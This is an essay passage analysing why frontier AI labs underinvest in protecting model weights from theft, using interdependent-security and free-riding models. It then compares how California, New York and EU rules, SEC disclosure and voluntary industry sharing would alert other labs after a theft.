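If a theft at one lab harms the others, each lab has too little reason to prevent it. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). One of their examples is an airline that screens its own luggage carefully but also carries bags transferred from another airline, which may not have screened them.

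A simple version of their model has two labs. An unprotected lab has a probability *p* of having its weights stolen, for a loss of *L*. Each lab also has a probability *q* of suffering the same loss from a theft at an unprotected rival, for instance because the thief gets an equally good model there. Protection costs *c* and prevents direct theft, but doesn't reduce the risk from a theft at the rival.

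If the rival is protected, a lab gains from buying protection when

*c* < *pL*.

If the rival is unprotected, it gains only when

*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*,

because the rival's failure might destroy the value of its model anyway. Say that *L* is $1 billion and that, over several years, *p* is 40% and *q* is 25%. The two limits are then $400 million and $300 million:

| Cost of protection to each lab | What the labs do if each decides alone |
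|---|---|
| Under $300 million | Both buy it |
| $300–400 million | Each buys it only if the other does |
| $400–550 million | Neither buys it, though both would be better off if both did |
| Over $550 million | Neither buys it, and they would not gain by doing so together |

With no protection, each lab expects to lose $550 million: $400 million from its own risk and $150 million from its rival's. The last limit comes from that total. In the third row, a lab that buys protection pays more than it saves for itself, because part of the saving goes to its rival. The table leaves out everyone else a thief might attack with the model, such as hospitals and governments. Counting their losses would justify spending more.

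The second row depends on the assumption that a lab can suffer the loss only once. That assumption fits the loss of a technical lead, which a thief can't take away twice, but not the damage from repeated attacks on the lab's network, so a rival's weak security may discourage a lab less than it does in the model.

Competition makes the problem worse. UDN reports that Rosen, the former White House official, thinks the delays caused by stronger security would make OpenAI and Anthropic less competitive. A shared commitment or a legal minimum could reduce this cost, because both labs would adopt the protection at the same time. If protection costs a lab $450 million, including $100 million from losing ground to its rival, neither lab buys it alone. If both adopt it together, neither loses ground and the cost falls to $350 million each.

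Hal Varian studied a related problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). Sometimes a group's safety depends on its least careful member, as when an army enters a city through the lowest part of its wall. The member with the least to gain relative to its costs then sets the level of protection, and the others have no reason to build their parts higher. Adding members makes the group less safe, because any of them may be the weak one.

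A thief who would accept any frontier model can target the least protected lab. GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking, but it was still among the best models of its time. If Anthropic had reached SL5 while OpenAI stayed near SL3, a state that could not get Mythos Preview might well have settled for GPT-5.5. If the thief wants one particular model, such as an unreleased one that is clearly ahead of the rest, only its owner's protection matters.

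### Reasons the harm may stay small

A lab with a stronger model than the stolen one keeps its lead over the thief, so the theft of the second-best model may change little for the lab with the best one. The theft matters more for labs whose models are weaker than the stolen one.

Rivals also benefit if the victim responds to a theft by auditing the open-source software they share and reporting the flaws it finds, because every lab that installs the fixes is safer. But publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look. Mosk cites earlier research which found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. He found no such increase from the extra flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed, but a lab that installs updates slowly could still end up less secure.

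A theft that becomes known may help the other labs most by making them more careful. In the earlier example, three labs each faced a 15% risk after the first theft. If a warning led them to take precautions that halved this risk, the chance of another theft would fall from 39% to 21%. If the precautions cut each lab's risk to 4%, the chance would be 12%, lower than before the first theft. The remaining labs could therefore end up safer than they were if the theft became known, but it could only make things worse if it stayed secret.

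### Who has to be told

None of this helps unless somebody tells the other labs. Two American states have passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with its AI Act. The three differ in when a lab must report a theft of weights:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
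|---|---|---|---|
| Which thefts count? | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Those that result in death or bodily injury | Serious breaches, including theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| How fast? | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Within 5 days of learning of it |
| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

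The injury condition excludes what seems to be the most likely kind of theft, in which a spy agency copies a model and uses it quietly, without injuring anyone as far as the lab would know. Both states also require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But in SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft of weights becomes one only after it has injured or killed somebody. Read literally, neither deadline covers a quiet theft, however dangerous the model is.

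New York's law was originally broader. When signed in December 2025, it covered theft of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The amended definition, in the text published by the New York State Senate, has the same injury condition as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government, which opposes many state AI laws, might challenge both states' laws.

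Even a theft that meets the condition might not lead to a warning to other labs. California exempts these reports from its public records law. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention other labs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes similar rules in New York, where the new office may share reports with other government bodies. Both states will publish yearly summaries without names, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A summary that appears months after a theft and doesn't name the victim or the vendor involved would give other labs little to act on.

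The deadline probably matters less than whether a lab has to report at all. If each remaining lab has a 15% yearly risk, spread evenly over the year, the chance that one of them is robbed before a 15-day deadline is about 2%, compared with 0.4% for a 72-hour deadline. But the risk may be much higher just after the first theft, because a thief who got in through a shared vendor has good reason to try the vendor's other customers before anyone closes the route.

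Investors might learn of a theft before regulators do. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to investors. Anthropic recently went public, according to CBS News, and a theft of its best model would surely be material. Every other lab would see the disclosure, but the rule does not require technical details, and the government can ask for a delay on national security grounds.

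### Whether labs warn one another

Labs can also share information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. A warning about a stolen model or a compromised vendor would fit that description. Since nobody has confirmed a theft, outsiders can't tell whether a member whose weights were stolen would use the arrangement to tell the others.

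The victim has good reason to hesitate, because it would bear the embarrassment, and perhaps lawsuits and lost customers, while its competitors got most of the benefit. The same problem makes labs spend too little on security, and a voluntary agreement doesn't remove it.

The encryption warning shows that the industry can share information quickly in easier circumstances. Anthropic gave its results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others issued a joint statement supporting the NSA's warning on the day it came out. The circumstances were easier because no company had to admit that it had failed to protect something, and finding the flaw was good publicity.

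According to UDN, Rosen argues that the federal government needs to be more involved, partly so that labs can get security expertise and classified threat assessments. The government could also tell other labs how the thief got in, which vendor the thief used and roughly what the stolen model can do, without naming the victim. The other labs might guess the victim because there are so few frontier labs, but they could start checking the same vendor that day.
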